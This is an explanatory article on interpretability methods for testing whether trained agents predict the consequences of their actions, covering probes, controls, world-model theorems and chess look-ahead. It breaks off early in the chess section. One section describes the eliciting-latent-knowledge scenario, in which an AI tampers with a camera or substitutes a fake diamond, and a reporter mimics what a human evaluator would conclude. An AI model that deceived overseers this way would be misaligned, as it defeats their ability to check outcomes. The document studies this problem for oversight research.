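# Probing trained agents for the predicted consequences of their own actions

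## What does it mean for an agent to predict the effects of its actions?

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes a situation and repeatedly chooses actions in it. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that operates a computer for someone. Most current agents are neural networks. Developers train these networks instead of writing out rules, so even the developers do not know in advance what a finished network computes between its input and its choice of action. Interpretability research studies those internal computations, including whether they carry information about the consequences of the agent's actions as well as the current situation. Researchers look for this information mainly with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

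The puzzle game Sokoban provides a small example. The agent moves one square at a time around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target. It can push a box but never pull one, so a box that enters a corner stays there. *PACE* (2026), a paper on decision timing in long tasks, calls this an unrecoverable deadlock. In one possible position on an eight-by-eight board, three of the four boxes are already on targets. The last box is against the top edge, one square left of the top right corner. The agent is immediately left of the box, and the free target is in the same row, three squares left of the box. If the agent moves right, it pushes the box into the corner and the level becomes unsolvable. The solution is to walk around beneath the box (down, right, right, up) into the corner square and then push left three times.

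Suppose a researcher stops the game at this point, before the agent has moved, and inspects its activations. What could there be to read?

### States, actions and rewards

In Sokoban, the state s is the full arrangement of walls, boxes, targets and agent. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. The transition function T gives the next state, s' = T(s, a), from the current state s and an action a. The next state is certain in Sokoban, but in an environment with randomness, the transition function gives a probability for each possible next state. The transition function is part of the environment, so replacing the agent with another would not change it.

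Reward is the score that developers train the agent to collect. In the version of the game that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used, every step costs 0.01, a box pushed onto a target earns 1, a box pushed off a target costs 1, and getting all four boxes home earns a further 10. Value is the total reward to expect from here on, usually with later rewards counted for less:

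V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ is the reward for the one after, and E is the average over any randomness. The discount factor γ was 0.97 for Bush and colleagues' agent. Value depends on the policy as well as the state, because it sums the rewards that this agent will collect.

### Four things a probe might find

Now let two agents face the same board. A weak one is about to push right. A strong one is about to walk round.

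| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Box one square from the corner | The same |
| The agent's coming actions | Right | Down, right, right, up, then left three times |
| Future state of the world | Box in the corner for good | Box on its target after seven moves |
| Value of the position | About −0.3 | About 9.1 |
| Outcome of the candidate action "right" | Box in the corner | Box in the corner, though this never happens |

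(The values follow from the rewards above. The strong agent pays for seven steps and earns 11 on the last of them. The weak agent has nothing ahead of it but step costs until the episode runs out, after 115 to 120 steps.)

Finding the box's current position in the network's activations shows little, because the network receives the whole board as input. But in a game with fixed rules, much of the future follows from the present state. A powerful enough probe could therefore read the current position from the activations and compute the future itself, which could be mistaken for a prediction made by the network.

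An agent's future actions are facts about its policy, though they are easy to mistake for facts about the world. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) shows that an agent's activations can help predict the first without helping predict the second. Chung and colleagues trained several kinds of Sokoban agent, then trained further networks to predict either an agent's next five moves or whether it would stand on a randomly chosen square, painted blue, within five moves. For MuZero, which searches through a learned simulator before each move, access to the agent's internal plan raised the share of five-move sequences predicted entirely correctly from 40% to 87%. For another agent, which had no simulator, access to its activations moderately improved predictions of its moves but not of whether it would reach the blue square. Chung and colleagues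 suggest that this agent ignores the paint, which has no bearing on reward. They leave open whether its activations contain a plan or only represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

This subject is mostly about the future state of the world, which comes in two versions. One is what will happen, given what the agent goes on to do. The other is what would happen after a candidate action, meaning any action the agent could take now, whether or not it takes it. The two are the same for the weak agent, which makes the candidate move "right", but they differ for the strong agent, which rejects it. Even if the strong agent's activations contain the information that a push to the right would leave the box in the corner, that push never happens, so no record of the agent's games will include it. To test for this information, a researcher has to copy the game, make the rejected move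 in the copy and note the result. In either version, a predicted outcome is whatever the activations indicate will be true of the world after an action.

Value compresses all this into one number. From a low value, a researcher can infer that the position has gone bad, but not how. The value might be the same whether the box is in the top right corner, the box is in the top left, or two boxes are blocking each other. A probe could therefore separate good positions from hopeless ones perfectly without containing any information about where any box will be.

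The network's architecture is another reason to treat these quantities differently. Bush and colleagues' network ends in a small policy head and a small value head, which compute the scores for the next action and the estimate of value as weighted sums of the same final activations. This design guarantees that a probe can read the next action and the value near the output, much as it can read the present state near the input. The design doesn't require the network to represent the box's future position anywhere, so if a probe finds it, the network learned to represent it during training.

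### Planning at the moment of decision

The strong agent might walk round the box because it foresees what a push would do, or because training left it with a habit, such as never pushing a box toward a corner without a target. The habit requires no prediction, but on this board it produces the same moves as foresight.

Bush and colleagues define planning by three conditions: the agent forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions; it evaluates them by predicting their consequences; and the plans influence what it does. On the example board, the network would have to represent the push to the right or the walk round as a possible course of action, predict where the box would end up, and choose its move partly on that basis. Earlier definitions in the field also required the agent to consult an explicit model of its environment. Bush and colleagues instead accept any method of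 predicting consequences, so their definition can be used for networks whose methods nobody designed.

A model-based agent, such as MuZero, has an explicit simulator of its environment, either given or learned, and uses it to try out moves. A model-free agent learns to act well without being given or taught a simulator. The label "model-free" describes how people built and trained the agent, so the trained network may still contain a world model in a looser sense, meaning any part of it from which one could compute the effects of actions on the environment.

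Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), distinguishes planning at decision time from planning in the background. In background planning, the developer uses a model to generate imaginary experience and trains the policy on it. Predictions about corners shaped the network during training, but the finished policy can react to a corner without making any. Only planning at decision time implies that a predicted outcome should be present in the activations when the agent chooses. Finding a predicted outcome there doesn't show that the agent is planning, because a network might compute where the box will land and not use the result.

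### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that stay fixed after training, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The activations change with every board. Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a model-free agent whose memory carries over from move to move. It has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory holds 2,048 unlabeled numbers, 32 for every square of the board.

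To train a probe, the researcher picks a question with a fixed set of answers. One of Bush and colleagues' questions was in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off a given square: up, down, left, right or never. They ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes, saved its activations at some 106,600 steps, and took the correct answers from what the agent did later in the same episode. The probe keeps 32 weights for each of the five answers. To score answer k, it multiplies the activations at the square, g, by that answer's weights and adds up the products:

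l_k = w_k · g

The prediction is the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the 160 weights until the correct answers tend to score highest. A test on 1,000 further episodes, from a separate set of levels, shows whether this also holds on new boards.

The probe is linear, so it can only weigh and add its inputs and can do little computing of its own. If it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the computing. Bush and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of probe on the raw board, one of several controls needed before a probe's result means much. They measured performance with macro F1 rather than plain accuracy because most squares have no further pushes, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Macro F1 scores each of the five answers separately, counting both false alarms and misses, and averages the five scores.

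The labels matter as much as the probe. On the example board, the correct label for the box's square is "right" for the weak agent and "left" for the strong one. Each label records how the agent's future actions will move the box. Neither records what would happen if the agent made the move it rejected, so a probe trained on these labels can succeed without testing whether the agent predicts that outcome.

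A probe also shows only that information is present, so researchers test whether the network uses it by changing the activations and watching the output. In activation patching, they replace some activations with those from another input. Suppose a second board is identical to the first except that the free target is in the corner, so the strong agent should push right. The researcher saves a few chosen activations from that run and puts them into the network while it processes the original board. If the agent now pushes the box into the corner, which is useless on the original board, its choice depends on the swapped activations. The test doesn't show what those activations represent. They might carry the target's position (which is present state), a high value for the right-hand side, or the instruction to move right.

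Ablation is a cruder intervention, in which the researcher sets part of the activations to zero or some neutral value and sees what the agent can no longer do. If the agent starts pushing boxes into corners but otherwise plays as before, that part contributed to avoiding corners. If the agent can no longer play at all, the result is harder to interpret, since the network may have lost something as basic as the location of the walls. Bush and colleagues used a third kind of intervention. They added the probe's weights for a chosen answer, w_k, to the activations at a square to see whether the agent would then act as if that answer were true.

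### The diamond in the vault

Much of the interest in this question comes from the problem of overseeing AI systems. An overseer who sees only an agent's outputs may want to know what the agent's computations imply will happen next, especially where the overseer cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences produce a good video by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. A predictor that forecasts the video correctly in such a case must have taken the tampering or replacement into account somewhere in its computation. The Alignment Research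 Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as distinguishing cases in which a model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases in which the same model predicts that it will only appear to.

Christiano and colleagues point out that if one trained the system to answer questions about the diamond, two very different systems would pass the training. One translates the predictor's internal picture of events into honest answers, while the other works out what a human would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give the same answers on every case that people can judge correctly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this concern in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the feedback is perfect during training but the evaluator would err in some situation outside it, a training method that has no preference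 among equally capable agents may produce the one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every agent that is fully capable by the training score will be the imitator. The result covers methods that select agents by behaviour alone, and Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as one direction for future work.

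Probing an agent's internals does not by itself remove the ambiguity. If a researcher trains a probe on cases where the diamond is in the vault exactly when the camera shows it there, the probe may track either the diamond or the camera image, and the researcher cannot tell which from its score on similar cases. Sokoban is easier in this respect because the agent sees the whole board, so what it observes is the true state of the game. Researchers can also run a copy of the game to get the true outcome of any move, including moves the agent never makes.

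## How can a probe's success be shown to come from a prediction?

The fixed rules that let a researcher find the true outcome of any Sokoban move also make a probe's success hard to interpret. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy π with no randomness, so that π(s) is the move it makes in state s. The next state is then

s₁ = T(s₀, π(s₀))

and repeating the step gives s₂, s₃ and the rest of the game. The whole future is a function of the present state. (If the agent has a memory, as Bush and colleagues' does, the present state has to include the contents of that memory.) For a candidate action a, the calculation is shorter still, because one application of the transition function, T(s₀, a), gives the outcome.

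A powerful enough probe could therefore learn the rules and do the predicting itself, even on a network whose activations only copy the board. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an encoding keeps all the information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

### Usable information

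Mutual information between a network's activations and the future does not show whether the network is making a prediction. It measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, for a reader with unlimited computing power. Processing data can never increase its mutual information with anything else, and a network computes its activations from its observations, so the activations cannot hold more information about the future than the observations did. A network that plans well therefore scores no higher on this measure than one that copies the board.

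The two networks differ in how much work they leave for the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone who can't do that. Xu and colleagues therefore first fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X gives about Y is

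I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the best predictor's uncertainty about Y without X as input, where "best" means best in the family. The second is the uncertainty that remains with X as input. Uncertainty is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave the true answer. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, the first term is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the true answer a 90% probability has 0.15 bits of uncertainty left, so it has extracted 0.85 bits.

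If V contains every possible function, the formula reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a narrower family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A network that works out where a box will land makes that fact available to a linear probe, even though the board already determined it. So a probing study should test whether the future is easier to read from the activations than from the agent's input, and the answer will always depend on the chosen family of probes.

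### What the input and the architecture already provide

The most direct comparison is to train the same kind of probe on the raw observation, which tests whether the answer was already easy to read from the input. Bush and colleagues' probes on the agent's activations far outperformed those on the raw board. They also tried probes that read a three-by-three patch instead of a single square, which increased the number of weights from 160 to 1,440. The larger patch helped the raw-board probes considerably but the activation probes very little. This suggests that the network had already brought the relevant information from the surrounding squares into each square's activations.

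Subtracting one score from the other can mislead, however. Suppose a network discards everything obvious about the future and keeps only the surprising cases. A probe on its activations might score below a probe on the observation, even though the activations hold something valuable. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose giving the second probe both inputs:

gain = performance(observation and activations) − performance(observation alone)

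One test used a probe for parts of speech on RoBERTa, a language model. The plain difference between the probe's score and a baseline's suggested that this information faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself had faded.

A network's architecture can also make facts readable before any training. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that builds molecules step by step and could read chemical properties such as drug-likeness from its activations. Probes on an untrained network of the same design, with random weights, scored essentially the same for every property, and within 0.005 for drug-likeness. The result came from how the network received its atoms and passed information between them, so the probes showed nothing about what the network had learned.

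*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It recommends treating the random network as the null hypothesis. Twenty random versions are enough for this test, because a trained network that outscores all of them gives a p-value below 0.05. Researchers also used random weights as a baseline for the chess network Leela. A higher score than an untrained network's shows that training made the fact easier to read, but training may only have improved the network's description of the present.

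### What the probe does itself

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. No rule of grammar connects words to these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Its selectivity is

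selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 21.6 points on random ones, so the larger probe's high score on real tags is weaker evidence about the network.

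Control tasks for an agent need to account for how far the episode has gone. Late in a Sokoban episode few pushes remain, so a probe that only detects how far the episode has gone can often answer "never" correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether patching in a given hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed, and early states succeed more often than late ones. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so they were using information other than position.

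Researchers also disagree about what a high control score means. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method scored 74.48% on random tags. By the selectivity measure, it would rank as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

Selectivity has a more basic limit for predicted outcomes. It measures a probe's capacity to memorise arbitrary labels, but the worry is that the probe learns a rule of the game. Some rules are so simple that a probe too weak to memorise much could still learn them.

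Testing on new levels has the same limit. It rules out memorised boards if no game contributes cases to both training and testing. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 household games to train its probes, 36 others to choose the layer and settings, and 134 unseen games for the test. But the rules are the same in every game, so a probe that had learned them would still pass the test.

Keeping the probe small addresses this more directly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also varied its size in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using decoders with one, two and four layers to extract ten-move plans from a language model navigating a grid. They argue that larger decoders should consistently do better if the decoder is doing the navigation, but the two-layer decoder did best overall. This is modest evidence, because a large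 decoder trained on 3,000 routes may also do worse through overfitting. Requiring the decoder to output all ten moves at once seems a stronger precaution, because it prevented the decoder from building a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier answers.

A poor score from a large probe can also be uninformative. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained two-layer probes to predict a model's future hidden states, but the results did not settle whether the model was planning.

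### Choosing cases that separate the explanations

Other controls change the test cases instead of the probe. If "go left" nearly always succeeds and "push the wall" never does, a probe can predict success from the command alone. Testing on cases where the same action had different outcomes removes this shortcut. In Guo and colleagues' household games, a probe on the command's text fell to about chance on such cases.

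If every label comes from the agent's own games, a probe may also succeed by reading the agent's coming action and inferring the result from it. Including candidate actions that the agent does not take rules out this shortcut, because the agent's choice no longer reveals the result. Guo and colleagues ran up to six candidate actions from each state in the simulator, including actions that failed.

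Most facts about the world do not change from one step to the next, so a probe can also do well by reporting the present. *CTE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate software, found this problem in a check that compares a model's predicted states with the true states and does not read activations. Models could earn credit by copying values they had already seen, and the benchmark withholds those scores. It proposes running the same future without the intervention and giving credit only where the predicted value differs from the result of that run. The same rule can apply to an activation probe, which would be scored only on cases where the action changes something.

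### Changing the activations

All these controls concern what a probe can extract, which may differ greatly from what the network uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models complete rhyming couplets and probed the activations at the line break, before the second line began. The probes could read the coming rhyme in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, across five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching at the line break had almost no effect, while patching at the last word of the first line worked well. Those two models kept relying on that word and made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break.

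Interventions need controls too. Bush and colleagues added their probes' vectors to the agent's activations to make it take the longer of two routes. At the first layer this worked in 94.6% of levels, but random vectors of similar size also worked in 33.7% on average, with very wide variation. Without that baseline, a success rate of 40% might have been mistaken for strong evidence that the probes' vectors steer the agent.

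A failed intervention is weak evidence that the network ignores the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have redundant pathways, so another pathway may compensate. Arghal and colleagues found that patching a single layer of their navigating model changed nothing, but patching all layers together at certain positions changed its choice of action.

### The locked drawer

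An invented example, with invented numbers, shows what can still go wrong. A language-model agent plays a text game with a drawer that starts closed and locked. Each turn of the key switches the drawer between locked and unlocked. The command "open the drawer" succeeds only when the drawer is unlocked.

A researcher collects 1,000 positions. The key has turned zero times in 300 of them, once in 500 and twice in 200, so the drawer is unlocked in 500. In each position the researcher gives the model the command as a candidate action, records the activations at its last word, and then runs the command in a copy of the game. Linear probes have to predict whether the drawer will be open afterwards.

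| What the probe reads | What it learns to report | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | Will be open | 50% |
| Word counts from the game's text so far | Will be open | 80% |
| The network's activations | Will be open | 98% |
| The network's activations | Is unlocked now | 98% |

The command is the same every time, so the first probe can only guess. The second can count the turns of the key, but a linear probe can only set a cut-off on that count. The best cut-off is "at least one turn", which is right in 800 cases and wrong in the 200 where a second turn locked the drawer again. The activation probe does much better. If it also beats a probe on a network with random weights and succeeds on new games, the trained network has learned to work out something that the word counts do not give.

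The last row shows why the probe may not have found a prediction. "Will be open" and "is unlocked now" have the same answer in all 1,000 cases, so the two labels produce the same probe. The network may be tracking the lock without computing what the command will do, in which case the probe has found the precondition of the outcome rather than a prediction of it.

Several of the earlier controls don't detect this. The drawer is closed before every command, so a baseline that always predicts "no change" scores only 50%. Testing the same action with different outcomes doesn't help, because only a difference in the present state can then change the result. An intervention might not settle the question either. If activations from an unlocked drawer make the agent try to open a locked one, the agent may just have a habit of opening drawers it represents as unlocked.

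The researcher could vary the action by adding "look at the drawer" as a second candidate in every position. A probe that reads only the lock would then fail, because it would predict that an unlocked drawer will open when the agent only looks at it. But a linear probe could still score perfectly on a network that stores the lock state and the command separately and never combines them. The probe can give one point for "unlocked" and one for the command "open", and predict an open drawer when the total is two.

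A harder test uses an action whose effect reverses with the present state. Suppose the agent can either turn a key or wait, and the probe must predict whether a drawer will be unlocked afterwards. Turning the key unlocks a locked drawer and locks an unlocked one, while waiting changes nothing. No weighted sum of "unlocked now" and "turns the key" gives the right answer for all four combinations, and if they are equally common, the best such a sum can score is 75%. If a linear probe on the activations reaches 98%, the network itself has combined the state with the action. The random-weights control still matters, because untrained layers also mix their inputs and might make the combination readable by accident.

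### A checklist for reading a study

1. Does the label record a present fact, the agent's own action or a later state of the world, and how often do these differ in the test cases?
2. What does the same kind of probe score on the agent's raw input, and how much do the activations add to it?
3. What does it score on the same network with random weights?
4. How large is the probe, and how well does it learn random labels?
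5. Do the test cases come from games that played no part in training the probe or choosing its settings?
6. Does the probe still succeed when the action changes something, when the same action has different outcomes, and when the agent would not have taken the action?
7. Could the probe get the answer by adding up the action and a precondition?
8. Do changes to the activations alter behaviour in the expected direction, and by more than random changes of the same size?

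## Must a capable agent contain a model of what its actions do?

Searching an agent for predicted outcomes is more promising if a capable agent must know what its actions lead to. It isn't obvious that a capable agent needs this knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps looking and reacting needs no internal copy. The good regulator theorem of 1970 is nearly the opposite claim, that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. But under that theorem's definition, any fixed rule from states to actions is a model, even one that gives the same action in every state.

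Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough on a varied enough set of multi-step goals, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct its environment's transition function to within a known error. They conclude that any such agent has learned a predictive model, whether or not anyone built one into it.

### What the theorem assumes

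The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. It is Markov, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, and these probabilities never change. It is fully observed, so the agent sees the whole state. The agent must also be able to reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

Sokoban doesn't meet this last condition, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Chess doesn't meet it either, because pawns never move backwards. The theorem as proved therefore doesn't cover these games or irreversible outcomes in general, which are often the ones an overseer most wants to foresee. It would cover a Sokoban level with a restart button.

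The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far as inputs and never chooses at random. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned from a single reward and has no input for a goal, so its policy is not goal-conditioned.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each requiring a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. More than one sequence may satisfy a goal. For example, a robot that has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order, then return to its charger, has two acceptable sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three in this example.

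Finally, the agent must be competent. Regret is how far it falls short of the best possible agent, and the theorem assumes a limit δ on it for every goal up to depth n:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

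### Recovering a probability from choices

Suppose a robot can push a door's sticky handle, and each push opens the door with probability p. After each push, the robot can come back and try again. A researcher who can see only the robot's choices can estimate p as follows.

1. Fix a number of attempts N, say ten, and a threshold k.
2. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. Either it turns left first and the door then opens at most k times in ten attempts, or it turns right first and the door opens more than k times.
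3. Record which way the robot turns. The researcher doesn't need to run the attempts.
4. Raise k from zero to ten and note the smallest value, k*, at which the robot turns left.
5. Estimate p as k*/N.

The same steps for every state, action and outcome give the whole transition function.

The method works because the robot can always get back to the door, so its chance of success depends only on its first turn and on p. The number of openings, X, follows the binomial distribution:

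P(X = r) = [N! / (r!(N − r)!)] pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ

If the door opens half the time, the chance that it opens at most four times in ten is 38%, and at most five times is 62%. The best robot therefore turns right for k ≤ 4 and left for k ≥ 5, which gives an estimate of 0.5. If the door opened 80% of the time, the robot would switch at k = 8.

A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.4, it can turn left at k = 4, because a 38% chance of success is just over 60% of the best available chance, 62%. It can't turn left at k = 3, where it would succeed 17% of the time instead of 83%. The switch must therefore come at k = 4, 5 or 6, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

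### The error bound

For an estimate p̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each attempt takes two sub-goals (push the handle, then get the required result) and the opening turn takes one, so N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. For a fifty-fifty transition the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
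| 11 (5 attempts) | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 201 (100 attempts) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

With δ = 0.1, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74 at the short depth, but only from 0.45 to 0.55 at the long one. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed at only a tenth of the best possible rate, yet at depth 20,001 the error is at most 0.016.

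If an outcome is certain or impossible, p(1 − p) is zero and the estimate is exact. The estimate is less useful for rare outcomes. If a push has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the handle, a hundred pushes will probably not break it, so even at k = 0 the best possible agent bets that the handle won't break, and the estimate is zero. An agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions at depth 201 without any information about how likely such an accident is.

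Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the procedure still worked. The agents were model-based, though the procedure had no access to their models. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not whether a model-free network would contain one.

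### Agents with only immediate goals

The result fails for myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must reach at the next step. To pursue such goals optimally, an agent must identify the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that is. It will choose a door that opens 90% of the time over one that opens 80%, and it will make the same choice if the figures are 2% and 1%.

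Richens and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so any set of choices is compatible with any value of a given transition probability, from 0 to 1. Deeper goals avoid the problem because the researcher can measure the agent's choices against the threshold k.

### Objections and extensions

One objection is that no real agent is competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all goals in complex environments, and proposes certifying only the parts of the world that an agent models well. The original proof requires much less than competence at every goal, since competence at the paired goals used in its procedure is enough. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) allows the agent to fail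 on some of those paired goals, and recovers a partial model covering only actions that reliably have their intended result. But its proof assumes that failure on one goal is independent of failure on the others, which seems doubtful, because a robot that is wrong about one door will probably fail many of the goals that involve that door.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only a limit on average regret, but its guarantee covers only the average error. The agent's model could still be badly wrong about a particular transition.

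*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that picks its first turn by tossing a coin always gets at least half of the best possible success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also proves that the theorem holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if all states look identical to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. With no time limit, a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the handle ten times without noticing, and it can do no better. The only decision that requires knowledge is the first turn, for which the robot needs to know about p. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, a robot that saw the same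 thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing p at all.

Nayebi does use observations. The agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will produce a given observation. Suppose half of the bets have odds of at least 75 to 25 one way or the other, and average regret is 0.02. On those bets, the agent picks the less likely side with an average probability of at most 6%. This shows that it can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but it doesn't show what probabilities the agent assigns, because a 60% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same bet. To recover the probabilities, the researcher has to offer the agent a choice between the event and a lottery with known odds, and then vary the odds.

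Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the theorem's goals are unnatural. Few people, for example, want a door to open at most four times in ten. They consider an agent that maximises a single reward, which is closer to how most game-playing agents learn. Someone who initially knows nothing about the environment gains information from learning the agent's optimal policy equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is 46 bits, just enough to record the best action in each state. The transition function of such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy reveals very little of it. The network may contain more than its policy reveals, but a model of only what matters for reward may also be enough. The original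 theorem depends mainly on the variety of goals, and Guo and colleagues have based a training method for language-model agents on that variety.

### What follows for probing

The recovered model covers the kind of outcome that a probe for predictions should find. It gives the probable results of every action in every state, including actions the agent would normally reject. But the procedure recovers this model by combining the agent's choices over many goals, while a probe reads the activations at one decision.

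It can be possible to recover p from a policy that never computes it. For the sticky door and a hundred attempts, the policy could be a list that gives the correct first turn for each k from 0 to 100. Anyone could recover p by finding where "right" changes to "left" in the list. But for any one goal, the policy only looks up one entry, so its activations at that moment need not contain anything about the door beyond the answer "left" or "right".

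Richens and colleagues write that a sufficiently capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of those activations. This follows only for the activations across all the goals taken together. At any one decision, the agent's turn gives a single yes-or-no answer about p. A researcher who halves the range each time needs about seven such answers to find k* among 101 values. The proof doesn't require the network to collect these answers in one place or make them readable by a linear probe. Richens and colleagues also say that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

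The number of possible goals grows enormously with depth, so a network of limited size that handles most of them probably computes its answers from shared knowledge of what actions do, rather than storing them in a list. This is a plausible reason to look inside such agents, but the theorem doesn't prove that they work this way.

The procedure also has an advantage over a probe, which may learn the rules of the game from its training labels. The procedure isn't trained and uses the same steps for every agent, so the recovered model can't have come from the procedure. But it can miss knowledge that a probe would find, because an agent might know exactly what its actions do and still plan so badly that it exceeds the limit on regret.

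Nayebi's result about memory bears more directly on an agent's internals. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both must bet the same way both times, and its average regret on the two bets is at least one third. Low regret on such bets therefore requires different memory states. In the earlier example, the locked drawer looks the same after one turn of the key as after two, so an agent that bets well on whether it will open must remember something that separates the two cases. A record of whether the drawer is unlocked would be enough, as would a transcript of the game, but neither is a prediction of what the command will do.

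## Does a chess network represent moves that have not been played?

A chess position contains almost everything an agent needs to choose a move, so the agent has little need to remember how the position arose. Most of the difficulty lies in working out where each move would lead. Strong chess programs usually do this by search. They try a move on an internal copy of the board, then the replies to it, then the answers to those replies. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is such a program, but its neural network also plays well without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether that network has learned to look ahead on its own, computing later moves in order to choose the present one.

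### A network that plays without searching

Leela's policy network takes in one position and outputs a probability for every legal move. A slightly smaller version of the network, playing on the website Lichess using only these probabilities, reached a rating above 2600. That is well below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, with 768 activations per square. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. In every layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. Each head computes a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and this weight controls how much information one square receives from the other.

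The network scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves (the source square) and the square where it lands (the target square). Information about the present move therefore has to end up on those squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares of those moves, so they looked for it there.

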